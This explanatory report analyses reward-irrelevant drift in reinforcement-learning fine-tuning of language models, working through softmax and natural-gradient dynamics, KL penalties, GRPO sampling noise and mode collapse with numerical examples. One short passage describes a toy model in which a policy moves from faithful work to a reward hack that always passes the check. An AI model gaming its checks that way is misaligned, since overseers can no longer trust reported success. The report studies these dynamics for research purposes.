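# Reward-irrelevant drift in fine-tuned policies: how answer probabilities change without a reward signal, and how this is measured

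## What is reward-irrelevant drift?

Reward-irrelevant drift is a change in the probabilities of a model's answers during reinforcement learning that differences in reward do not justify. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. A question often has many good answers, and probability can shift substantially among them while the average reward stays the same. Probabilities can also shift when the rewards are pure noise, and on questions whose answers were never scored.

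### Policies, rewards and updates

A policy is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers to a prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that training on human feedback usually treats a whole completion as a single action, so each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning began.

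Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are correct and receive a reward of 1, while C is wrong and receives 0. For example, A and B might be two valid proofs of a theorem, and C a proof with a gap in it. Because A and B receive the same reward, they form an equal-reward class, and the ratio of their probabilities, 5:3, is their within-class odds.

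A neural network computes a number called a logit for each option, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Real language models do this token by token, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but the example simplifies this by giving each answer its own logit. Logits of −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between the logits. The odds of A to B are the exponential of the gap between their logits, which is 0.51 here, so the odds are about 1.67.

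In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained to predict human preferences, supplies the rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks each answer right or wrong, as in the example. With either kind of reward, most algorithms use the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward. The reference policy earns 0.8 on average, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2 and C has an advantage of −0.8.

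A policy-gradient update samples an answer from the current policy and moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises that answer's log-probability, with a step proportional to the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the step. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising A's probability lowers the total probability of the other answers, and nothing in the step restricts that decrease to C.

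Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, draws several answers per prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four correct answers with a reward of 1 and one wrong answer with a reward of 0. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. These advantages are the same whether the four correct answers are all A, all B or a mixture. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that because all correct answers share one advantage, GRPO doesn't specify how probability should divide among them.

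The last tool is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a policy π and the reference policy π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

summed over all answers y. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Many training recipes subtract it from the reward after multiplying it by a coefficient β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one gives the optimiser more room to pursue reward.

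### What the reward alone would produce

Deciding whether a change is irrelevant to the reward requires knowing what the reward alone would have produced. In the example, the average reward rises as C loses probability, regardless of how the rest is split between A and B. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises the RLVR objective, whether it always gives the same answer or spreads its probability over hundreds. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describes the objective as flat over the set of fully correct policies. Reward maximisation alone therefore has no single end point from which to measure drift.

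Adding the KL penalty supplies one. The quantity to maximise becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Define a new distribution T(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖T).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals T, so T is the only best policy. Dymetman gives this proof, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives nearly the same one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which fine-tuning researchers later largely rediscovered.

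What T does to the odds between A and B takes two lines:

T(A)/T(B) = [ π₀(A) · exp(r(A)/β) / Z ] / [ π₀(B) · exp(r(B)/β) / Z ]

= π₀(A)/π₀(B) whenever r(A) = r(B).

The exponentials cancel, and so does Z. In the example the odds stay at 5:3 for every value of β.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls T the "reward-tilted reference". This report uses the name slightly more broadly, for any policy made by multiplying the reference probabilities by a function of the reward alone and then rescaling them to sum to one. The exponential is one such function. Another multiplies the probabilities of correct answers by 1 and those of wrong answers by 0, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference and discarding the wrong answers. Dymetman calls the resulting policy the filtered model and shows that T approaches it as β shrinks towards zero. Of all policies that give only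 correct answers, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Odds A:B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5:3 |
| Tilted, β ≈ 1.23 | 0.5625 | 0.3375 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5:3 |
| Tilted, β ≈ 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 5:3 |
| Filtered, β → 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.00 | 5:3 |
| A drifted policy | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 5:1 |

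The drifted policy in the last row gets exactly the same expected reward as the tilted policy with β ≈ 0.56. The reward explains the fall of C from 0.20 to 0.04 and the proportional growth of A and B. The remaining change, with A going from 0.60 to 0.80 and B from 0.36 to 0.16, is drift. B has lost almost half its original probability although it was correct every time. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.11 for the tilted policy and 0.21 for the drifted one, so nearly half of the drifted policy's divergence added no reward.

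One problem with this baseline is that T, the tilted reference, is the optimum only if the training objective includes the KL penalty, and many RLVR recipes leave it out. Lambert's lecture lists recent examples: the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy, and in his own group's work on terminal agents a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. T is still a usable baseline without the penalty because it describes a policy that only the reward has moved. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, because it trains on the model's own samples. However, total divergence can be small even when there is a real shift between A and B.

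The proof also assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman gives a toy case with five answers, three of them correct. One policy keeps the reference's proportions among the correct answers but is wrong 7% of the time. A second is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer. If β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective. When the network can represent only policies like these, optimisation therefore favours accuracy over keeping those proportions. I would still count this as drift, because the three correct answers earn the same reward, but it comes from the network's limits, so better sampling would not fix it.

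Some researchers reject the reference odds as a standard. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider it a fault that these odds persist. If the reference policy gives one correct solution a thousandth of the probability of another, so does the optimal policy, and lowering β does not help the rarer solution, as the paper's project page (2026) notes. Lochab and colleagues argue for a uniform split among correct answers because it retains the most probability in the worst case if some of those answers stop working. By that standard, even the filtered model's 5:3 split is too uneven. These arguments concern which policy is desirable, whereas drift is the change in training that no difference in reward explains, so the starting odds are the natural baseline for measuring it. If a developer adds a term to the objective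 that rewards evenness, and A and B move to 1:1, the added term explains the change.

### Where drift can occur

The running example shows drift in its simplest form, a change in the odds between equally rewarded answers. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the result, analyses a toy model of the same form, a softmax policy over three actions, two of which share the highest reward. These two might be ways of completing a coding task that differ only in whether the model expresses happiness or distress. In the simulations, the policy-gradient update widens any initial lead one has over the other. Geodesic extends the argument to differences that do not appear in the scored answer. Two internal motivations that lead to the same actions during training earn the same average reward, so the odds between them are also within-class odds, even if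 no one can observe them. Geodesic calls these models intuition pumps and says they do not prove that large language models behave the same way.

Drift can also occur when the reward carries no information. If A, B and C all receive a reward of 1, exp(r/β) is the same for every answer and cancels against Z, so T is the reference policy. The same holds if a coin toss decides each reward, because every answer then has an average reward of 0.5. Under either scheme, any movement away from the reference policy counts as drift, including movement between A and C. The two schemes differ in practice because GRPO turns a constant reward into advantages of exactly zero, so the reward term produces no update. A coin toss gives some answers in the group a positive advantage and others a negative one, so the reward term produces an update determined by chance.

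The remaining possibility is drift on prompts without a reward, or in traits that appear only on those prompts. The KL-penalised objective is an average over prompts, and the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* relies on each prompt's optimum being independent of the others. For a prompt without a reward, the tilted reference is the reference itself. However, a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves the objective on one prompt can also alter the answer probabilities on another.

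*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports an extreme instance. Its starting model mixes two conditional policies, Alice and Bob, whose prompt sets contain the same underlying questions. Reinforcement learning on Bob's set improved accuracy on that set but reduced accuracy on Alice's to 0%, and a probe of which policy the model was following shifted to Bob with a probability near 1. Training on Alice's set had the reverse effect. The paper attributes the failure to the selection of one policy over the other rather than to lost ability, which is plausible because the two sets share the same questions. Since the model is contrived, the result shows that such spillover can be total, but not how common it is.

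Reward-irrelevant drift is different from change caused by a hidden preference in the reward. In Geodesic's second toy model, a policy can do a task faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time and has an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always passes the check and has an average reward of 1. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy first learns the faithful method, then moves to the hack with enough further training. This shift is unintended but still reward-driven, because the hack has a higher average reward.

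Even a small unnoticed difference in reward can look like drift. Suppose that the checking program wrongly rejects B one time in ten because it misreads the notation. B then averages 0.9 where A averages 1. With β at 0.1, the tilted reference multiplies the odds of A to B by exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7, which raises them from 5:3 to roughly 4.5:1. An observer who believed the two rewards were equal would report a large drift where there was none. With a smaller β, an even smaller error is enough. At β = 0.001, which the project page of GX-Chen and colleagues gives as an example of weak regularisation, a difference of 0.001 in average reward has the same effect. A claim of drift therefore depends on evidence that the average rewards were equal once length penalties, format checks and the checker's mistakes are included.

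### Other names for it

"Reward-irrelevant drift" is a descriptive label, and most of the relevant papers use other terms that only partly overlap with it. Lochab and colleagues call the flatness of the objective "objective indifference" and the resulting loss of variety "diversity collapse". Geodesic describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the likelier of two equally good answers pulls further ahead. "Likelihood displacement" occurs when answers that training should favour become less probable as a side effect of updates on other answers.

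*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the drift "outcome-level mode collapse" and attributes it to the expected-return objective itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. This is consistent with objective indifference if the paper's claim is about how the policy changes during training, not about which final split is optimal. The objective has the same value for every split between A and B, so it cannot favour one split, but following its gradient from an uneven start favours the answer that is already more probable.

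Drift and collapse can also occur independently. If a policy moved from 5:3 towards 1:1 and no term in the objective accounted for the change, it would have drifted while becoming more varied. Suppose instead that A has a reward of 1, B 0.9 and C 0, and that β is 0.01. The reward-tilted reference then makes A about 37,000 times as likely as B, which removes nearly all variety, but none of this change is drift because the objective accounts for it.

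## Why does the likelier of two equally rewarded answers gain ground?

Two correct answers to a prompt have the same advantage, so training rewards each sample of either equally. But the more likely answer is sampled more often, so under the standard policy gradient its logit rises faster and its lead widens. Other update rules keep the lead constant or shrink it. The running example is small enough to work out each case exactly.

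### The softmax gradient

Let z(y) be the logit of answer y, π(y) its probability, r̄ the average reward of the current policy and α(y) = r(y) − r̄ the advantage. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward. A small increase in z(y) raises π(y) at the rate π(y)·(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of every other answer k at the rate π(k)·π(y). Multiplying each change by the answer's reward and adding them up gives

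∂r̄/∂z(y) = π(y)·r(y) − π(y)·Σ π(k)·r(k) = π(y)·α(y),

where the sum runs over all answers k. Each logit therefore moves at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The probability appears in the formula because an answer contributes to the update only when the model samples it.

The logarithm of the odds between two answers is the difference between their logits, so for infinitely small steps

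d/dt ln( π(A)/π(B) ) = π(A)·α(A) − π(B)·α(B).

This is Theorem 3.1 of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, and it holds for any rewards. If A and B earn the same reward, they share one advantage α, and the right-hand side becomes

( π(A) − π(B) ) · α.

In the running example, where the advantages of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, one step of size 1 changes their logits by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. A's logit rises by 0.04 more than B's, so the odds of A over B rise from 1.667 to 1.667 × exp(0.04), or about 1.735. The new probabilities are 0.531, 0.306 and 0.164. B's probability has risen slightly, but it would be 0.314 under a reward-tilted reference with the same probability of C.

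The change in the odds depends on the sign of α as well as the size of the lead. Suppose the wrong answer C is split into two wrong answers with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. Both have an advantage of −0.8, so the same step lowers their logits by 0.12 and 0.04, and the odds between them fall from 3 to about 2.77. The softmax gradient thus makes the probabilities of correct answers less even and those of wrong answers more even. The probabilities of answers with the same middling reward can become less even and then more even, because the average reward rises past theirs as the policy improves.

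The effect depends on reward relative to the average, so it doesn't require correct answers to have a positive reward. Geodesic notes that adding a constant to every reward leaves the dynamics unchanged, and that multiplying all rewards by a positive number only changes the speed.

### Other update rules

The same change in a logit has a larger effect on the policy when the answer is common than when it is rare. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. In practice this means multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax policy, F has π(y) − π(y)² on its diagonal and −π(y)·π(k) everywhere else. Multiplying F by the list of advantages gives

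π(y)·α(y) − π(y)·Σ π(k)·α(k) = π(y)·α(y),

because the advantages average to zero under the policy. The result is the ordinary gradient, so the natural gradient must be the list of advantages itself, up to a constant that has no effect on the probabilities.

A natural-gradient step of size 1 therefore changes the three logits by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The probabilities become 0.572, 0.343 and 0.084, and the odds of A to B stay at 1.667. The new policy is exactly the reward-tilted reference with β = 1. If training continues for a total time t, the policy is the tilted reference with β = 1/t, so exact natural-gradient training never drifts.

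A model could also store the probabilities directly, without logits. The gradient with respect to the probabilities is the list of rewards, (1, 1, 0), and subtracting its mean keeps the probabilities summing to one. A and B then gain equal amounts, while C loses twice as much as each gains. By the time C reaches zero, A has 0.6 and B has 0.4, so the odds of A to B have fallen from 5:3 to 3:2.

The table compares the three rules at equal probabilities of C, and therefore at equal average reward.

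| Probability of C | Odds A:B, softmax gradient | Odds A:B, natural gradient | Odds A:B, direct probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (start) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.10 | 1.93 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 0.01 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| 0.001 | 9.5 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0.0001 | 27.7 | 1.67 | 1.50 |

All three columns maximise the same average reward, so the drift comes from the update rule and the parameterisation together. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* claims in its abstract that collapse is independent of the optimisation algorithm, which the natural-gradient column contradicts. The abstract also says that the log-odds evolve linearly in the difference between two rewards. This is true of the natural gradient, under which equal rewards leave the log-odds unchanged, but it does not match the paper's own Theorem 3.1, where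 each advantage is multiplied by a probability.

The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes another rule, under which the policy settles at a softmax over the rewards. Two equally rewarded answers would then end up equally likely, whatever their starting odds.

It is hard to say which column a language model resembles. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes policy gradients as highly sensitive to the choice of parameterisation. It also notes that preconditioning, the family of corrections that includes the natural gradient, often takes a lot of computation. Language models choose each token with a softmax, which suggests the first column is the closer match, but their logits are not free parameters because they all depend on the same weights. The usual optimiser, Adam, also divides each parameter's step by a running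 estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If A and B each had their own logit and the gradients were exact, Adam would move both logits by nearly the same amount and the odds would hardly change, but this argument does not apply directly when the weights are shared.

A practical model of GRPO matches the second column. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes its approach from population genetics, where the natural-gradient dynamics have long been known as the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to the share times its relative fitness. The developers use a few dozen scored groups to measure how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much selective advantage it has. They fit one learning constant on a completed run and then predict how the behaviour will spread. In this model, a behaviour with roughly zero advantage stays at its starting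 prevalence.

This conflicts with the softmax result less than it seems to. A and B are both correct, so each has a positive advantage until C disappears. A behaviour with zero average advantage, such as a verbal habit, typically occurs in both right and wrong answers. The softmax gradient moves the habit's odds away from even among right answers and towards even among wrong ones, and these effects partly cancel. If the habit is independent of correctness and every combination has its own logit, they cancel exactly when the model is right half the time. Above that accuracy, the more common variant gains. The report compares predicted and realised gains in reward across 318 post-training runs, so its evidence is stronger for behaviours that the reward selects than for frozen ones.

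### How far the odds go

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that the lead keeps widening throughout training when both answers earn the maximum reward, assuming exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Its Proposition 2.1 concerns a mixture of fixed policies whose weights come from a softmax, and a single answer is the simplest case of such a policy. The first part, which follows from earlier work by Mei and colleagues in 2020, states that every component with less than the maximum reward eventually loses all its weight. The second part states that if two components both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's strictly increases. The paper presents the second part as new, to its authors' knowledge.

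Geodesic credits that paper with the first proof and gives a more elementary one. Let D be the logit of A minus the logit of B, and suppose D starts above zero. Under a softmax, worse answers always keep a positive probability, so the best answers have a positive advantage. D therefore grows whenever A is the likelier of the two. For B to catch up, D would have to return to zero at some first moment. This is impossible, because D would have been positive, and therefore growing, at every earlier moment, which would leave it above its starting value.

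A strictly increasing ratio could still level off at, say, 3:1. A short calculation shows that it does not. Write S for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that π(y) = exp(z(y))/S. Then exp(−z(A)) falls at the rate exp(−z(A))·π(A)·α, which simplifies to α/S. The same holds for B, so the difference

K = exp(−z(B)) − exp(−z(A))

stays constant throughout training. Rearranging gives

π(A)/π(B) = 1 + K · exp(z(A)).

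In the running example, K is 1/0.3 − 1/0.5, or 4/3, and the formula gives 1 + (4/3)(0.5) = 1.667 at the start, which matches the initial ratio of 0.5 to 0.3. The softmax column of the table comes from this equation and the constant sum of the three logits.

The fixed sum of the logits also means that the odds of A over B grow without limit. C's probability goes to zero, so its logit must fall ever further below the highest one. If A's logit stayed below some ceiling, B's lower logit would too, and C's falling logit would lower the sum. A's logit must therefore grow without limit, while B's rises with every update from its starting value of −1.20 but levels off at −ln K, about −0.29. B's probability peaks at about 0.31, when C's is near 0.12, and then declines towards zero because A's logit outgrows B's.

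This takes a long time. When C is rare the average reward is 1 − π(C), so the advantage of a correct answer is only π(C). Applying the softmax formula to C gives

dπ(C)/dt = −π(C)² · [ (1 − π(C))² + π(A)² + π(B)² ].

Late in training, the bracket lies between 1.5, for an even split, and 2, for complete collapse. When it is near a constant c, π(C) is roughly 1/(ct). *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) states the same 1/t convergence rate for softmax policy gradient in general. The log-odds then grow at the rate (π(A) − π(B))·π(C), which approaches 1/(2t) as A takes over. Integrating this rate gives half the logarithm of t, so the odds grow in proportion to the square root of training time. Growth is slower at first. With C already rare and the split still 5:3, the odds would grow as t raised to a power of about 0.16.

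If the step in the worked example lasts one unit of time, C reaches 0.01 after about 63 units, when the odds are 3.75. It reaches 0.001 after about 570 units, when the odds are 9.5, and 0.0001 after about 5,300, when the odds are 27.7.

For large groups, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation multiplies all three logit rates by the same factor, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. C then falls roughly as 1/t², and the odds grow in proportion to t. The relation between the odds and the error rate doesn't change, so late in training a hundredfold cut in the error rate still multiplies the odds by about ten. The error rate is therefore a better guide than the number of steps to how much drift this mechanism can produce.

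The odds can drift further when the model starts out less accurate. Suppose A, B and C begin at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92, so that the odds of A to B are still 5:3 but accuracy is only 8%. By the time C has fallen to 0.04, the odds are about 9.9, compared with 2.4 in the running example. But the harder prompt drifts more slowly at first, at a rate of 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.018 against 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and few training runs take a very hard prompt to 96% accuracy. This may help explain why Plyusov and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Lochab and colleagues, found the strongest concentration on easy prompts.

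The drift on this path is also milder than in the previous section's example, where the odds had reached 5:1 with C still at 0.04. Under the exact softmax gradient, the odds reach 5:1 only when C has fallen to about 0.005. Large drift at a moderate error rate therefore needs another cause, such as chance variation in which answers enter a small group.

A fall in entropy doesn't by itself show that drift has occurred. Entropy, the sum of −π(y)·ln π(y) over all answers, measures how spread out a policy is. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce it during training. In the running example, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.75 by the time the softmax gradient has lowered the probability of C, the wrong answer, to 0.04. The natural gradient, which causes no drift, lowers entropy to 0.80 at the same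 point. About four fifths of the drop therefore comes from making the wrong answer rarer, which the reward is meant to do.

### Exponential or irreversible collapse

Lochab and colleagues reach a more dramatic picture by a similar route. Their Theorem 4.1 expresses the objective indifference described earlier: fully correct policies are stationary points, where the reward provides no further push. Theorem 4.2 states that a correct answer's expected contribution to a GRPO update is proportional to its probability, the advantage and the number of samples. Theorem 4.3 combines this with a softmax to obtain the expected change in the log-odds of two correct answers at each step:

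η · α · K · ( π(y₁) − π(y₂) ),

where η is the learning rate and K now stands for the group size. Apart from these constants, the formula agrees with the softmax result above.

The proof holds α constant, but α shrinks as the model improves and is zero at the stationary points of Theorem 4.1, so the paper's conclusion that the gap between the answers grows at an accelerating rate does not hold in general. With a constant α, the log-odds would eventually grow linearly and the odds exponentially. In the running example, the rate of drift starts at 0.04 and is below 0.006 by the time C reaches 0.01, even though the lead has almost tripled. GRPO's normalisation softens this decline but does not reverse it. The gap does accelerate early in training on a hard prompt, when nearly all answers are wrong, because the advantage stays near 1 while the gap between the correct answers grows.

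The paper's controlled experiment trains a softmax policy with three correct outputs among many. The log-odds of the initially preferred answer over the minority answers rise during training, and it ends up with most of the probability. The power law predicts the same result, so the experiment supports the feedback loop but not the claim that it speeds up.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the answer with the largest product of probability and advantage gains log-odds against every other answer. The paper takes this gain to be linear in time, so it claims outright that the odds grow exponentially. As that answer becomes more common, the paper argues, its product grows further, and the policy moves irreversibly towards giving it every time. Linear growth assumes that the products do not shrink, but for equally good answers they shrink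 along with the error rate.

When rewards are unequal, the answer that gains ground can change during training. Take three answers with rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The average reward is 0.77, so probability times advantage (reward minus the average) is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 for the first answer and 0.05 × 0.23 = 0.0115 for the second. The first answer therefore pulls ahead at first. But once the worst answer is rare enough, the average rises above 0.8, the first answer's advantage turns negative, and the second starts to overtake it. The concentration result in Proposition 2.1 guarantees that the second answer eventually wins. Geodesic's toy model of a rare reward hack behaves the same way.

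The claim still has some truth in practice. Mei and Osband note that softmax policy gradient can be exponentially slow to leave a policy that strongly favours a suboptimal answer. A training run of fixed length may well end before the reversal, and a rare answer may never appear in a finite group of samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also makes a weaker claim in a summary table near its end, that probability-weighted updates contribute to collapse even when rewards are equal. The softmax calculation fully supports this weaker claim.

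### What a KL penalty changes

The same paper describes collapse as independent of entropy and KL regularisation. Its theorem gives this claim little support, because the equation holds only "as long as the objective remains expected return", and adding a KL penalty changes the objective.

With the penalty, the softmax gradient has the same form as before, but a different quantity takes the place of the reward:

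f(y) = r(y) − β · ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ).

Each logit moves at the rate π(y)·(f(y) − f̄), where f̄ is the average of f under the policy. At the very start the policy equals the reference, the logarithm is zero and the penalty has no effect, so the first step is the one worked out above. As A pulls ahead, its f falls below B's. Let d be the amount by which the log-odds exceed their starting value, and m the simple average of f(A) and f(B). The log-odds then change at the rate

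( π(A) − π(B) )·( m − f̄ ) − β·d·( π(A) + π(B) )/2.

The first term widens the odds, as before. The second pulls them back towards 5:3, more strongly the further they have drifted. The probabilities stop changing only when f is the same for all three answers, which is the condition that defines the reward-tilted reference.

With β = 0.5 in the running example, the odds climb from 1.67 to about 1.80 after roughly six units of time and then return to 1.67, while C settles at 0.033. A developer who stopped training at the peak would therefore find drift that disappears with longer training. With a smaller β, the odds rise further and return more slowly, because the restoring term is proportional to β. Reasoning training commonly uses very small values of β, so a run could end long before the odds start to fall.

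This may reconcile the optimum with a finding that seems to contradict it. According to Lochab and colleagues, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR with a KL penalty amplifies the reference policy's imbalance among correct answers. The optimum preserves that imbalance exactly, so something else must cause the amplification. Possible causes include a temporary excursion of this kind and limits on what a network can represent. GX-Chen and colleagues criticise the KL-penalised objective for a different problem, the imbalance that remains even when training reaches the optimum.

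*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite error. It derives the same tilted optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability there. But a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a billion, and the proof describes where training should end, not the policies it passes through on the way.

Entropy bonuses need similar care because their effect depends on which choices they encourage to vary. One experiment in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training but eventually went to the first nearly 100% of the time. Picking uniformly among all 42 paths, which maximises the variety of paths, would favour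 the first destination by 5:1, and the bonus did not keep the policy even that balanced.

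## What moves the probabilities when the reward carries no information?

The equations above describe exact gradients, which average over every answer a policy could give. A real training step uses only a few sampled answers, and random variation in which answers are sampled can move the policy even where the exact gradient is zero. Rewards that carry no information isolate this effect, because any movement under them is drift.

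### Noise from sampling

In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the model draws ten answers and happens to produce six As, two Bs and two Cs, which is one more A and one fewer B than expected.

If every answer receives a reward of 1 and the algorithm subtracts the group average, as GRPO does, all ten advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. Without the subtraction, each sample raises the probability of the answer it contains. With a step size of 1 and the update averaged over the group, an answer's logit changes by its share of the group minus its probability, which is +0.1 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C. B becomes less likely, even though both of its samples received the full reward, because it appeared less often than expected. The odds of A to B rise from 1.67 to 2.04.

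Now a coin flip decides each reward, and we again subtract the group average. Suppose four of the six As, neither B and one of the two Cs are rewarded. Half the group earns 1, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and the logits of A, B and C again change by +0.1, −0.1 and 0. If every flip had landed the other way, the changes would have been −0.1, +0.1 and 0.

The last two updates average to zero over all possible draws and coin flips, but they still have nonzero variance. With n samples and a step of size 1, the constant reward without a baseline changes an answer's logit with variance π(1 − π)/n. Coin-flip rewards under GRPO give the same variance in any group that contains both reward values, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the advantages up to a typical size of 1.

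### Why runs get stuck near one answer

Suppose C has disappeared, A has probability x and B has 1 − x. Under GRPO's coin flips the log-odds of A to B then change with a variance of 4x(1 − x)/n per step. A small shift in the log-odds changes x by about x(1 − x) times that shift, so the variance of the change in x is roughly

4 · [x(1 − x)]³ / n.

With 16 samples, a typical step moves x by about 6 percentage points at an even split but by only 0.05 points at x = 0.99. At 0.99, about 85% of groups contain only A, and these groups produce no update because their advantages sum to zero over identical answers. The policy therefore drifts quickly near an even split and very slowly near either extreme, so long runs tend to finish close to a one-answer policy.

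The average change in the log-odds is zero whatever the current odds, and with unlimited time the policy would keep switching its preferred answer. But the number of steps needed to shift the log-odds by a fixed amount grows in proportion to the odds in favor of the preferred answer, so a run of fixed length can easily end before the policy first switches back.

This resembles genetic drift, in which the share of a gene variant in a finite population wanders by chance although the variant does nothing for survival. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, work out the comparison for the natural policy gradient. For two answers with noisy rewards that average r₁ and r₂, and a learning rate α, they find that the probability x of the first answer changes on average by

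α · x(1 − x) · (r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2) · (1 − 2x) · m

per step, with random fluctuations around this average whose variance is

α² · x(1 − x) · d₁

plus a smaller term of order α⁴. Here m and d₁ are positive quantities that depend on how noisy the rewards are. Kimura's equation for a population of N individuals has the same structure. The first term corresponds to natural selection, the second to mutation, and the fluctuations to genetic drift, whose variance is x(1 − x)/N. Matching the two variances gives N = 1/(α²d₁), so a learning rate of 0.01 with d₁ = 1 corresponds to a population of 10,000.

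When the two answers earn the same average reward, the selection term vanishes and the other two terms remain. The mutation term pushes the policy towards an even split. For k answers with equally noisy rewards of variance σ², the paper's general formula reduces to (α²σ²/2) · (1 − kπ), so any answer's probability tends to rise when it is below 1/k. In the running example, B and C would gain a little and A would lose. The natural gradient also causes drift when answers are sampled, though not when gradients are exact. Its noise fades less near probabilities of 0 and 1 because it enlarges the updates on rare answers.

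Genetic drift is a looser comparison for the ordinary softmax gradient. At x = 0.99, the variance of genetic drift is 25 times smaller than at an even split, whereas the softmax variance is about 16,000 times smaller. A softmax policy therefore moves away from probabilities near 0 or 1 much more slowly than a gene variant does. However, a softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, while a gene variant can die out and return only through mutation or migration.

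### Equal odds do not stay equal

With informative rewards, the feedback described in the previous section widens gaps that sampling noise creates. If A and B are both correct and start with equal probabilities, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but sampled training does not, because answers are rarely drawn equally often. For example, six draws from three equally likely answers split evenly only 12% of the time.

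Lochab and colleagues ran their controlled experiment, which has three correct outputs among 20, from several starting points, with 300 steps of GRPO and five random seeds for each. When the correct outputs started with equal odds, one came to dominate in every seed, the first output in three seeds and each of the other two in one. When the starting odds were 4:2:1, or even 1.5:1.2:1, the correct output that was most likely at the start won in all five seeds. Five seeds are too few to show that it would always win, since an output that wins 80% of the time would still win five in a row about a third of the time.

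According to the paper, the winning answer wins because of the first batch. That is probably too simple. A small lead produces only a small systematic push, and the noise is strongest near even odds, so several batches can reverse the order before the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the noise.

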